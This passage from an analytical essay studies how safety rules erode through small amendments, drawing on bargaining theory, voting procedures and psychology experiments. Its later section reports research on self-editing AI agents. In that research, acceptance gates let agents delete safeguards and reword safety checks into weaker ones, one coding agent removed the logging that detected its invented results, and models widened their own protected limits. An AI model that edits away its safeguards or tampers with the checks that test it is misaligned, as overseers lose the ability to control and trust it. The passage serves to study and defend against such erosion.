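With *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, this is 1% of the territory in every period. If the two states start with half each, the defender has nothing left after 50 periods. Keeping its half forever would have been worth 5 to the defender. Fighting at the start is worth 4, and yielding all 50 slices is worth about the same. The defender loses because it cannot make the challenger believe that it would fight over 1%.

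Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that does not affect either side's strength. With the same numbers, the challenger would take 10% at once and then stop, because the defender would rather fight than give up any more. When concessions do affect strength, the defender resists harder and each slice is only a tenth as large, but the challenger keeps taking slices.

Whether the slicing ever stops depends on how much strength each slice transfers. If a change in territory changes the odds of winning only half as much as before, the challenger's share rises from 50% and settles at 70%. If small changes in territory change the odds a lot, the side that starts ahead eventually takes everything or almost everything.

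At the company, the defender might be the head of the payment-checking team, who can take any cut to the board. An open dispute is damaging, and the team's chance of winning it depends on how much evidence of wrong payments it can collect. If each cut removes people who collect that evidence, the team is less able to oppose the next one. If the team had a guaranteed right to report to the board and its own budget for audits, its influence would depend less on its size, and the cuts might stop well short of abolishing it.

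Fearon finds that bargaining can end in war when the challenger cannot make its demands small enough, or when a single gain, such as the far bank of a river, might suddenly make it much stronger. A defender who cares enough about the future may then fight rather than make even the smallest available concession. This is a reason for the company to collect its proposed cuts into one yearly package, because the head of the checking team would be more likely to think the package worth disputing than any single cut.

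Fearon's defender knows exactly what is coming, but a real challenger can conceal its plans. In *Salami Tactics: Faits Accomplis and International Expansion in the Shadow of Major War*, Maass (2021) identifies five conditions that make the tactic attractive to states: retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, seizing a slice is easy, further gains are possible, and the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more. At the company, a manager might try to calm such fears by promising the team that this change is the last.

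Territory is a poor analogy for a safety rule in one respect, because when one state gains territory the other always loses it, while a change to a rule may leave everyone better off. Fearon explains how a defender can lose something worth keeping, but a checking team may also accept cuts to a rule because they are right.

### Requiring every amendment to beat the baseline

A baseline test can be a second vote. An amendment then passes only if one majority prefers it to the version in force and another, equally large, prefers it to the baseline. The two majorities can include different people.

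In the directors' example, A passes both votes. B beats A but loses 1–2 to the original, so the chain stops at A. On the map, the second amendment fails because (−3, −3) is much further from the favourites of directors 2 and 3 than (3, 3) is. The second amendment to the auditor's hours also fails, because departments 1 and 2 would each have fewer than the 30 hours they started with.

More generally, this requirement removes the advantage of going step by step. Every version that passes must beat the baseline in a direct vote, so the chair could have proposed it at the start. The chair can do no better than with the best single proposal, however many amendments there are and whether or not the voters look ahead. A chain of amendments also cannot end with a rule that everyone likes less than the baseline. A justified revision can still pass. If most directors think a $9,850 cap is better than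 a $1,000 cap, they can approve it in the second vote.

The second vote makes no difference when voters' preferences never form a cycle, as with the three directors who voted only on the cap, because any version reached through a series of majority votes would also beat the baseline directly. Like any baseline test, the second vote does help when reviewers ignore small losses.

Some harmful chains of amendments still pass. The first amendment to the auditor's hours passes both votes because two departments gain, even though it leaves department 1 with no checks. If department 1 handles the dangerous payments, the company may be much less safe. Preventing this requires a veto or a legal ban on falling below the earlier standard, regardless of what the majority wants.

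The test is also weak when the baseline is out of date. Suppose ordinary invoices have risen to $5,000, so that a $1,000 cap holds up nearly every payment. The directors might then prefer even a $50,000 cap, and a proposal for one would pass. Updating the baseline to, say, $6,000 would make the test useful again, but the chair would then have a strong interest in who sets the new figure.

The outcome also depends on who votes. In the case of the exempt suppliers, operations managers gain a majority on the committee after the first amendment. They prefer no checks to the original rule, so a proposal to end the checks would pass both votes. If the original committee held the second vote, the auditors could block that proposal, so they could safely agree to the exemption. The original committee would also have to approve any repeal of the second vote, since otherwise a determined chair would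 first propose abolishing it.

The requirement has a drawback even when it works. Directors 1 and 2 prefer B to A, but B fails the second vote because directors 1 and 3 prefer the original to B. Director 1 is in both majorities, yet the company ends up with A, the version that director 1 likes least.

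## Experiments on whether people notice and accept gradual change

A step test can fail because reviewers notice small losses and let them pass, or because they never notice them. The remedy depends on the cause. An auditor who thinks a two-point loss isn't worth disputing may object after seeing a total loss of 40 points, but one who has lost track of the starting point won't know to ask for the total. Psychologists have run experiments on both possibilities, most of them about dishonesty rather than rule-making, and the results conflict.

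The story of the boiling frog, which many people know as an illustration of unnoticed gradual change, is wrong about how frogs behave. In the story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is slowly heated, until it dies. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that a healthy frog tried to escape as the water warmed, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed. A few later experimenters claimed that healthy frogs would also stay if the water warmed slowly enough, but modern zoologists such as Victor Hutchison reject the story. A frog in slowly warming water becomes more and more active and leaves if it can, and one dropped into boiling water will probably die before it can jump.

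### Approving inflated estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, designed an experiment that resembles the review of amendments. Participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, which participants could approve or reject. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. One group saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then judged identical estimates of about $14 until round 16.

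The instructions were in effect a baseline test, because the jar was in view every time and its contents never changed by more than a few cents. The rising estimates exceeded the 10% limit as early as the fourth round, but participants who compared each estimate only with the previous one could easily have missed this.

In the first study, people who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. The difference was large, about 0.86 standard deviations in the number of approvals per person. Three more studies varied the task or the payments.

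| Study | Participants | What approvers earned | Approved after a slow rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of each estimate approved, with a risk of a $5 fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

People in the first study may have approved estimates they knew were false, so the high approval rates don't prove that they failed to notice the change. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents. A computer checked one approval in ten and imposed the fine if the estimate was too far out, so approving such an estimate cost 50 cents on average, leaving an expected gain of 6 cents. The fourth study removed this incentive by paying people only for being right. Approval fell sharply in both groups but remained higher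 after the slow rise, so this study is the paper's best evidence that people miss gradual change as well as tolerate it.

Gino and Bazerman attribute part of the effect to unconscious bias. In the third study, people who saw the slow rise decided faster than those who saw the jump (5.6 seconds against 7.4). When they later filled in word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", they also produced fewer words like "fraud". But the group that saw the jump had first seen ten accurate estimates, so they may simply have become better at recognising $10. The second study also fits this explanation. After 12 rounds, participants' own estimates of the jar averaged $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump. A reviewer who has seldom seen a rule in its original form could similarly misjudge how far an amended version is from it, even if their conscience has not weakened.

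People also got used to the sudden change. In the first study, only 3% of the group that saw the jump approved the first $14 estimate, but 37% approved the last one, five rounds later.

### Why the result is in doubt

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an internal investigation found that her research relied on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure*). Gino denies the allegations and sued the university. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but emphasised that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's counterclaim for defamation is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca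 Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The disputed papers that Chavez and Devine Guzmán mention date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the penny-jar paper is not one of them.

Gino's co-author Max Bazerman gave the more direct reason for doubt. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators disclose who handled the data in their joint papers, he stated that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement gives no sample size or effect size, and a small replication can miss a real effect, but the original figures are still not a sound basis for designing a review procedure.

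### Bribery in one step or two

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when people chose their own misconduct. In their first study, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a competitor for a $120,000 public contract. A public official gave the contract to the higher bidder and split it if the bids were equal. Some players could bribe the official with a private vacation, which would give them the advantage in every later round. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and then offer the vacation. The total cost was the same either way.

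Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the odds of bribing with the vacation were 4.82 times higher when the offer came all at once than when it came in two steps. If 20% of players had bribed with the vacation in two steps, for example, about 55% would have done so in one. Three further studies found the same pattern, including one with a larger online sample and one in which players won real money.

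Accounts differ on how much of an advantage the banquet gave players. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* puts it at a quarter of later rounds, while Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the experimenters co-wrote, puts it at half of later ties. The difference could matter because players who got half the advantage from the banquet would have had less reason to go on to the vacation.

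The players rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so they knew it was worse. The experimenters suggest that people find it easier to excuse one bad act as an exception than to excuse two in a row. Another, simpler reason may be that a person who has to act twice has two chances to stop. A change split into several amendments can likewise be stopped at each one, as Volokh pointed out for tax increases. Small steps help a proposer only if each is enough easier to get approved to make up for needing more approvals.

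Other experiments on people's own dishonesty support the slippery slope. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues let participants report their own scores on a task, then secretly checked each report against the participant's discarded worksheet. Participants cheated at double the rate of the other groups when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of applying their own standards. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. Gradual change made this more likely, and drawing people's attention to their own self-interest made it less likely.

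The two sets of results may both be right. The bribery game had only two steps, and each was an obvious bribe, whereas a small increase in the reward for cheating may not feel like a new decision. Nils Köbis also suggested that people are especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when decisions come in quick succession. If so, waiting a month between steps could weaken that reluctance, but a five-round game cannot test this.

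It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to a reviewer. Someone who approves a 10% increase in a spending cap is following the company's procedure and has no guilt to explain away, so they may lack both the reluctance that restrained the bribers and the self-deception that helped the cheats continue. The penny-jar experiment is a closer match because participants judged somebody else's figures, so its failure to replicate matters more.

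### When problems become rare

Gradual change can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged a long series of dots as blue or not blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. According to Scientific American, the experimenters then wrote hundreds of mock research proposals, which independent raters placed on a scale from ethical to unethical. As unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected proposals they would have accepted earlier.

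The effect persisted even when people were warned about it or paid to resist it. It also occurred when the shift was abrupt rather than gradual, according to a passage from the paper in the blog post *Prevalence bias* (2018). Daniel Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that awareness of the problem was not enough to prevent it and that nobody yet knew what would.

Suppose the company's auditor used to find 20 duplicate payments a week and now finds one. The auditor may start to flag invoices just for vague descriptions, and may believe that the standard has stayed the same. A later amendment that stops staff from flagging vague descriptions would then seem to relax the standard, although it only restores the original practice. When blue dots became more common instead, participants' idea of "blue" narrowed. Similarly, a committee that receives many extreme proposals may come to see moderate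 ones as harmless.

In both experiments, people seem to have judged each case against the cases they had recently seen, so their standards moved up or down with those cases. This result therefore doesn't refute the penny-jar result. A reviewer's feeling that a rule has become too loose or too strict is weak evidence that it has. Someone has to compare the rule with a written baseline, or re-judge a fixed set of old cases from time to time.

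### How long people remember what was normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) estimated which recent years shape people's sense of normal weather. They compared more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States with local temperatures. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but this increase shrank as the same temperatures recurred year after year. The pattern was consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

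Such a short memory limits how large a steady change can seem. Suppose the company makes one of its 20 two-point cuts in payment checks each year. A reviewer who compares the current level with the average of two to eight years earlier is, in effect, comparing it with the level five years ago. The gap is 10 points in the tenth year and still 10 in the twentieth, when the true loss is 40. Larger annual cuts would widen the gap, but continuing the cuts for more years would not.

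Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made people's language more negative after they had stopped remarking on the weather. Similarly, if complaints about a company's relaxed rule fall, that does not prove that relaxing it was harmless. However, the study was observational, and what people post is only a rough guide to what they notice. The Twitter users were also not conducting a review. A safety committee can look up an old rule more easily than a Twitter user can recall the winter of ten years ago, if someone thinks to do it.

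### Showing reviewers a rule's history

The format of a record also affects how serious a change looks. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly, and showed others whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming, but people who saw the yes-or-no record judged the warming's impact to be greater. Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Follow-up experiments suggested that this happened because people saw a sudden break in the yes-or-no record, although the underlying trend had none.

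The company could present its rule in the same way. A graph of the cap rises smoothly from $1,000 to $9,850, but the answer to "Can the agent send $5,000 without a person's approval?" changes from "no" to "yes" at the seventeenth amendment, when the cap reaches $5,054. That amendment is as routine as the others by the 10% criterion, but a reviewer who sees the answer change has a reason to ask whether the company wants this.

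Whoever writes the question decides which amendment changes the answer, though. If the question is about $1,050, the answer changes at the first amendment, and if it is about $9,500, only at the last. The board should therefore choose the questions when it adopts the rule, before anyone has an amendment to defend. The apparent break is also partly an illusion, so the display could make a justified revision look like a collapse. A fair history would show the current figure next to the baseline, the reasons for each amendment, and then the yes-or-no questions. It could also record outcomes, such as whether a wrong payment went through each month, to help reveal policy drift, which a history of the text cannot show. Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought a change was, but not what they decided to do about it, so we still don't know whether such a display would alter any votes.

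None of these studies tested expert reviewers on a real series of amendments. In most of them, the participants were students or other members of the public who judged pennies, dots, bribes or winters. Experts have written records and colleagues who may object, but they also have workloads and working relationships that are missing in a laboratory. Investigations of accidents such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster examine experts who made a real series of decisions, but they have no comparison group that faced the same change all at once.

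In an experiment, researchers could ask some compliance officers to review the 24 increases one at a time and others to review a single increase to $9,850. Half of each group would also see the original $1,000 cap. If the officers who saw the original cap approved at the same rate in both groups, a company could probably rely on better records. If those who went step by step still approved far more often, the company would need a limit that reviewers cannot waive.

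## Experiments with AI agents that edit their own safety instructions

AI agents are easier to experiment on than compliance officers, because researchers can give hundreds of agents the same starting rule, put each through its own series of amendments, and vary only the test that an amendment has to pass. Nobody has yet run this experiment on compliance officers.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the text and code around the model, such as its instructions, notes and tools. Several research systems improve an agent by letting an AI rewrite the harness without changing the model. An *acceptance gate* is the automatic test that determines whether the agent keeps an edit to its own instructions. It is a step test, because it usually runs the old and new versions on the same batch of tasks and keeps the new one if it does better.

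### Four safeguards against one mistake

Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, tested what such gates do to safeguards that overlap. They worked partly in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent runs errands for a user. The agent's notes contain logins for several apps. Some tasks are traps, in which the login noted for the app belongs to someone else. That login works, but the agent never needs it. A program checks whether the agent used it to act on the other person's account. The harness starts with four written safeguards:

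- **Owner labels:** every note names the person it belongs to.
- **Matching:** the agent uses a noted login only if it matches the user's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the user's.
- **General warning:** the agent uses only the user's logins and never acts on another person's account.

The other environment, OpsSim, simulates a computer service in which the agent clears out stale entries. Its traps tempt the agent to take a shortcut that also deletes something still in use. It too has four safeguards, including asking the owner before deleting anything.

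The researchers ran 411 loops under ten gate rules. In each round, a proposer suggested an edit and the gate accepted or rejected it. An accepted version became the starting point for the next round. Most loops had eight rounds, each with a batch of 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. In 393 loops, the proposer tried to delete one randomly chosen safeguard every round. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely, with instructions to make the agent cheaper to run. Because the deletions were planted, the results show what gates let through but not how often real agents would try to remove a safeguard.

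### Deletions that do no visible harm

Suppose the invoice company's agent has three instructions that guard against forged invoices. It must pay only suppliers on an approved list, pay only into the bank account on the supplier's record, and query unusual amounts. Either of the first two stops nearly every forgery, while the third stops only some. If the agent deletes the first instruction, the second still stops nearly every forged invoice. Tests show no new harm, and the agent may work a little faster.

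Such a deletion is *masked* in So and colleagues' terminology. They count a set of safeguards as protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. A deletion is masked if the set is protected both before and after it, and *exposing* if the set is protected only before.

A masked deletion reduces the *margin*, the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let harm through. If *T* is the current set of safeguards and *h*(*T*) is the rate of harm with that set, the margin is

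*m*(*T*) = min { |*T*| − |*T′*| : *T′* ⊆ *T* and *h*(*T′*) > 0.05 }.

To calculate the margin, one measures harm for every subset *T′* of the safeguards and finds the fewest deletions that leave an unprotected subset. The company's three instructions have a margin of 2, because forgeries get through once both the approved list and the bank account rule are gone. Deleting the approved list lowers the margin to 1, and then deleting the bank account rule lowers it to 0.

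In AppWorld, the researchers measured harm for all 16 subsets of the four safeguards. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model they used most, owner labels or matching was enough alone, while the account check and the general warning only reduced harm. The original harness therefore had a margin of 2. (The program that detected harm also counted the account check itself as a misuse. Correcting this raises the margin to 3 but changes none of the conclusions.)

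One self-editing loop shows that safeguards may be lost with few visible signs. Its gate accepted an edit only if the agent solved more tasks and did no new harm on any trap in the batch. The gate accepted three deletions, then rejected the deletion of the last safeguard five times in a row.

| Safeguards left | Margin | Harm with DeepSeek | Harm with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
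| All four | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Labels, matching, warning | 2 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Matching, warning | 1 | 0% | 35% |
| Matching | 1 | 2.5% | 57.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs on trap tasks that the gate never used, so 2.5% is one run. With DeepSeek, the harness seems about as safe at the end as at the start.

A baseline test that compared only the harm done with DeepSeek would not have helped here, because 2.5% is hardly distinguishable from 0%. In the earlier examples, each reviewer overlooked a small loss, and the losses added up to a large one. Here the measured losses add up to almost nothing, because the agent has lost its backups, which matter only when something else fails. A baseline test for this case has to compare the safety margin that those backups provide.

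More testing of the same kind is of limited help. If a deletion is masked, at most 5% of trap tasks can reveal new harm, so a batch with four traps catches it at most 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). At the measured rates, the figure was about 6%. A gate would need around 200 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm that occurs in 0.8% of them. Even a perfect measurement would show that the harness meets the 5% limit.

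### What each gate left behind

The table shows five of the gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. "Unprotected" is the number of loops that reached a state where harm exceeded 5% with DeepSeek.

| The gate keeps an edit if | Unprotected | Average final margin | Harm with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| It also does no new harm on the batch's traps | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
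| It solves more tasks and passes an audit of 120 runs on traps | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| It solves more tasks and stays protected when any one safeguard is removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| The gain in tasks solved is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The simplest gate did worst. Four of its six loops ended with no safeguards. The agents also got no better at ordinary tasks than the original harness, which solved 40% of them.

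The 120-run audit prevented every exposing deletion, but five of the six loops that used it ended with a margin of 1. In a version of OpsSim with only one safeguard against each kind of trap, the same audit rejected all 23 harmful deletions that the simplest gate would have accepted, and every safeguard survived. A large audit is therefore a good defence when safeguards don't overlap, but when they do, it protects only the last working one.

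The significance test preserved the most safeguards, although it did not check for harm. Understanding this result requires knowing why the simplest gate accepted so many deletions.

### Luck and real gains

Language models give somewhat different results from one run to the next. When the researchers compared a harness with an identical copy of itself, the copy scored better by chance often enough that the simplest gate accepted it about 36% of the time. The same gate accepted masked deletions 63% of the time, so most of the accepted deletions passed by chance. The rest passed because of small gains on the batches, which did not carry over to new tasks.

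Selecting the best of several noisy results makes this worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives how much to discount the winning score. If half the variation in scores among candidate edits is noise, an edit that scores ten points above the average of its rivals is probably only about five points better.

A significance test rejects most lucky edits. In AppWorld it accepted only 2 of 42 masked deletions, but it also rejected most useful edits. One edit that really raised success by 7.5 points passed the significance test in 8% of simulated batches, compared with 96% for the simplest gate. Over many rounds, some lucky edits still pass. In simulation, the chance that the significance test would leave an AppWorld harness unprotected was 19% by round 64 and 77% by round 200.

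The test offers much less protection when a safeguard really does slow the agent down. So and colleagues compare the two situations to population genetics, where a mutation with no effect can spread by chance and a useful one spreads by selection. Let *g* be the average gain in success from an edit, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and *n* the number of tasks. The size of the gain relative to the noise is

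*z* = *g*√*n* / σ.

The simplest gate accepts the edit with probability roughly Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A significance test at the 5% level accepts it with probability roughly Φ(*z* − 1.645). If the edit makes no difference, *z* is 0 and the significance test accepts it about 5% of the time, however large the batch. If the edit has a real effect and *z* is 1, the test accepts it 26% of the time. With four times as many tasks, *z* is 2 and the test accepts it 64% of the time.

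A larger batch is therefore better at detecting real gains, including the gain from no longer obeying a safety rule. The researchers demonstrated this in OpsSim by having some owners never reply when the agent asked for permission to delete. The agent could not finish those tickets unless it stopped asking. The table shows how many of six loops lost their protection under the significance test. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

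| Tickets lost by asking the owner | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – |
| 3% | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | – |
| 32% | – | 4 | – |

The number of tickets lost per batch explains most of this pattern. If the new version solves every ticket that the old one does, the test accepts it only if it solves at least five more. (Five coin tosses all come up heads about 3% of the time, which is below the 5% limit, but four do so about 6% of the time.) When asking loses 15% of tickets, a batch of 20 contains about three lost tickets and a batch of 40 about six. When asking loses only 3%, a batch of 40 contains about one and a batch of 120 about four, so over several rounds at least one batch of 120 will probably contain five.

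The results for 120 tasks are less certain than the others, because the researchers had only 60 ordinary tasks and 60 traps and had to repeat some of them. If they had counted each task once, 4 of the 10 accepted deletions would have failed the test. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem.

The gate in each of these loops worked as its designers intended, since the edits it accepted did raise success. A careful study at the invoice company might likewise show, correctly, that the agent pays more invoices on time when it no longer has to wait for a manager's approval. A larger study would make that result more convincing, but it still wouldn't measure what the approval was for.

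### The same text with a different model

The harness is text, so an operator can reuse it with a different model, for example to save money or because a provider has replaced the old one. If nobody retests the safeguards, the result is a kind of policy drift in which the rule stays the same but the model following it changes.

So and colleagues tested this by running the final AppWorld harnesses with Qwen3-30B. They compared only harnesses that were still protected when run with DeepSeek, the model used before the switch. Harnesses from the significance test misused logins in 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for harnesses from the simpler gates, including the gates that checked the batch's traps.

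Owner labels and matching were interchangeable safeguards for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the harness had kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without the labels. Deleting the labels therefore seemed to remove a spare safeguard when the model was DeepSeek, but it removed the main one for the next model, Qwen3-30B.

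However, Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between the two groups of harnesses was only 2.5 percentage points. The 57.5% in the earlier table shows that lost margin can lead to harm, but it is not a forecast of a typical model change's effect.

The researchers also ran GEPA, a published tool that rewrites prompts to improve an agent's score. All three times, it left the credential rules unchanged. But Qwen3-30B misused logins with two of the three final harnesses, in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. GEPA had changed how the notes described stored logins in a way that encouraged the agent to use them. DeepSeek still followed the credential rules, but Qwen3-30B sometimes followed the notes. Comparing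 only the safety rules would have revealed no amendment, just as the company could leave its $1,000 cap alone and redefine "transfer". The evidence is thin, since the harm occurred on only two or three of 20 tasks with each of the two harnesses.

### Two remedies and their costs

One remedy is to freeze the safety text and let the agent rewrite everything else. In four loops where a language model edited freely, the researchers reset the safety text to the earlier version before each test. The final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in the free-editing loops. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. Despite the freeze, the agents found useful improvements elsewhere in the harness.

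A freeze on protected limits works better as a technical lock than as an instruction. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026), a model that could change its own settings widened a protected limit in 25 of 72 requests when there was no safeguard. A software lock blocked every such change in 167 cases.

An agent's behaviour can still change when text is frozen, though. One of the four agents added a tip elsewhere in its instructions that discouraged extra account checks. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found a related problem with restoring old text. An agent built up memories while its description of itself favoured quick, decisive answers. When Tallam restored the original, more cautious description, about two-thirds of the shift in behaviour remained, because the agent still had the memories. The experiment was small, with another model scoring the answers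 to five tasks, but it suggests that an organisation can restore a baseline's wording without restoring its effect.

The other remedy is a gate that tests the agent with each safeguard removed in turn and accepts an edit only if the agent stays protected every time. In AppWorld this took about as much computing as the 120-run audit and kept more safeguards in all six matched loops. Four of the six loops still ended with a margin of 1, because each test used only 30 runs and some unsafe versions passed by luck. The gate also tests only whether safeguards are present, not how well they are worded. In all three loops where a model edited freely, it let the matching rule become weaker.

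Rewording a safety rule is probably closer to what real agents would do than deleting it outright. Across the free-editing loops, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, and seven of them relaxed a check. Most made the account check conditional or dropped it. One proposed rewording required the agent to check the account only if it already doubted who owned the login. With that wording as the only safeguard, the agent did harm in 63% of trap tasks, compared with 38% under the original wording. The accepted edits also raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average, so they were not simply mistakes.

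The remedies have the greatest drawbacks when the safeguards take up much of the agent's time. In one version of OpsSim, the agent could take only three steps per ticket, which left little time for precautions.

| Gate in three-step OpsSim | Tickets solved | Harm on traps | Unprotected loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 100% | 29% | 5 of 6 |
| Solves more tasks, with "ask the owner" frozen | 95% | 0% | 0 of 6 |
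| Stays protected when any one safeguard is removed | 65% | 0% | 0 of 6 |

With all four safeguards in place, the agent solved only 27% of tickets, so there was a good case for revising the rules. Freezing one safeguard let the agent delete others that were blocking its work, and it then did almost all of that work without harm. Those deletions look like a justified revision, while deleting "ask the owner" as well would have been erosion. The agent's success rate rose in both cases, so the researchers could tell them apart only because they had measured harm for every combination of safeguards and knew which one mattered. Testing with each safeguard removed doesn't require that knowledge, but it preserved backups that kept this agent from solving about a third of its tickets. Whether the backups are worth keeping depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely a safeguard is to fail.

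### Predictions that failed

Before each round of experiments, So and colleagues recorded their predictions and froze the code that would judge them. Of the 177 predictions, 113 proved right, 49 proved wrong, 9 were partly right, and 6 could not be settled by the experiments. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, 7 came out as predicted. Three others found a smaller effect than predicted, two found a stronger one, and two found that a gate that checked for harm protected less than expected. For instance, the researchers had predicted that checking the batch's traps would protect every loop when safeguards don't overlap, but five of the six loops lost their protection because each kind of trap was too rare to turn up reliably in a batch.

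None of these failures reverses a main claim, but they affect how much to rely on each claim. The researchers attributed the AppWorld results to luck only after they had predicted real gains there and failed to reproduce them. The effect of batch size has better support, because the researchers predicted roughly where protection would fail before running the loops.

The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only two environments, with one type of harm and four safeguards in each. In other cases, strong models often behaved well without any written safeguard. After the researchers deleted a simulated shop's rule that the agent must ask customers to confirm changes, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. Deleting a rule like that has no effect until someone switches to a model that doesn't ask without being told to.

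### Failures that a safeguard count would miss

Margin depends on a list of safeguards identified in advance, and agents in other experiments have become less safe in ways that such a list does not cover. An edit can damage the test itself, so a gate needs to rely on evidence the agent can't alter. *Darwin Gödel Machine (2025)* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In one experiment, the developers scored the agent on whether it stopped inventing results for tools it had never run. So and colleagues recount that it removed the logging used to detect the invented results. The developers had hidden the scoring code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

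An agent can also change through experience, without any edit to its safety rules. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect lessons from its past work for three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. Models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually, whereas a customer-service agent seemed stable for 50 rounds and then deteriorated suddenly, after a customer gave it a high rating for a refund it should have refused. A gate designed to detect large changes might catch the sudden decline but miss the gradual one.

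Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) proposed a "semantic floor", which checks that an edited safeguard still behaves like a reference version and not merely that it is still there. This is a baseline test of behaviour, and it should catch some of the rewordings that a count of safeguards would miss. But a masked deletion can pass it, because the agent behaves the same with the current model. In a simulation by So and colleagues, a gate that required every version to stay protected never exposed the harness but let the margin fall to 1. (Where rules are precise enough, a logical comparison of two specifications can cover everything they permit rather than a sample of behaviour.)

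Like Kahn's small decisions, edits to an agent can be harmless separately but unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one edit lets Bob use any bank account the agent knows about, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Either edit is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. The researchers considered only pairs in which the original agent and each single edit were safe and neither edit impaired the agent's work. They found 43 pairs that were unsafe together, and 18 sets of three in which every pair was safe but the whole set was not. The rate of unsafe pairs was 14% in one benchmark and 1.5% in another, so it depends heavily on the tasks.

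Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has *n* versions of each of three components, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations of two or three components, which is 1,300 for *n* = 10 and 9,200 for *n* = 20. Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the combinations the agent uses as it works. This left a failure rate of at most 1.27% and required checks on only 20–34% of the agent's actions.

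### Testing old versions again

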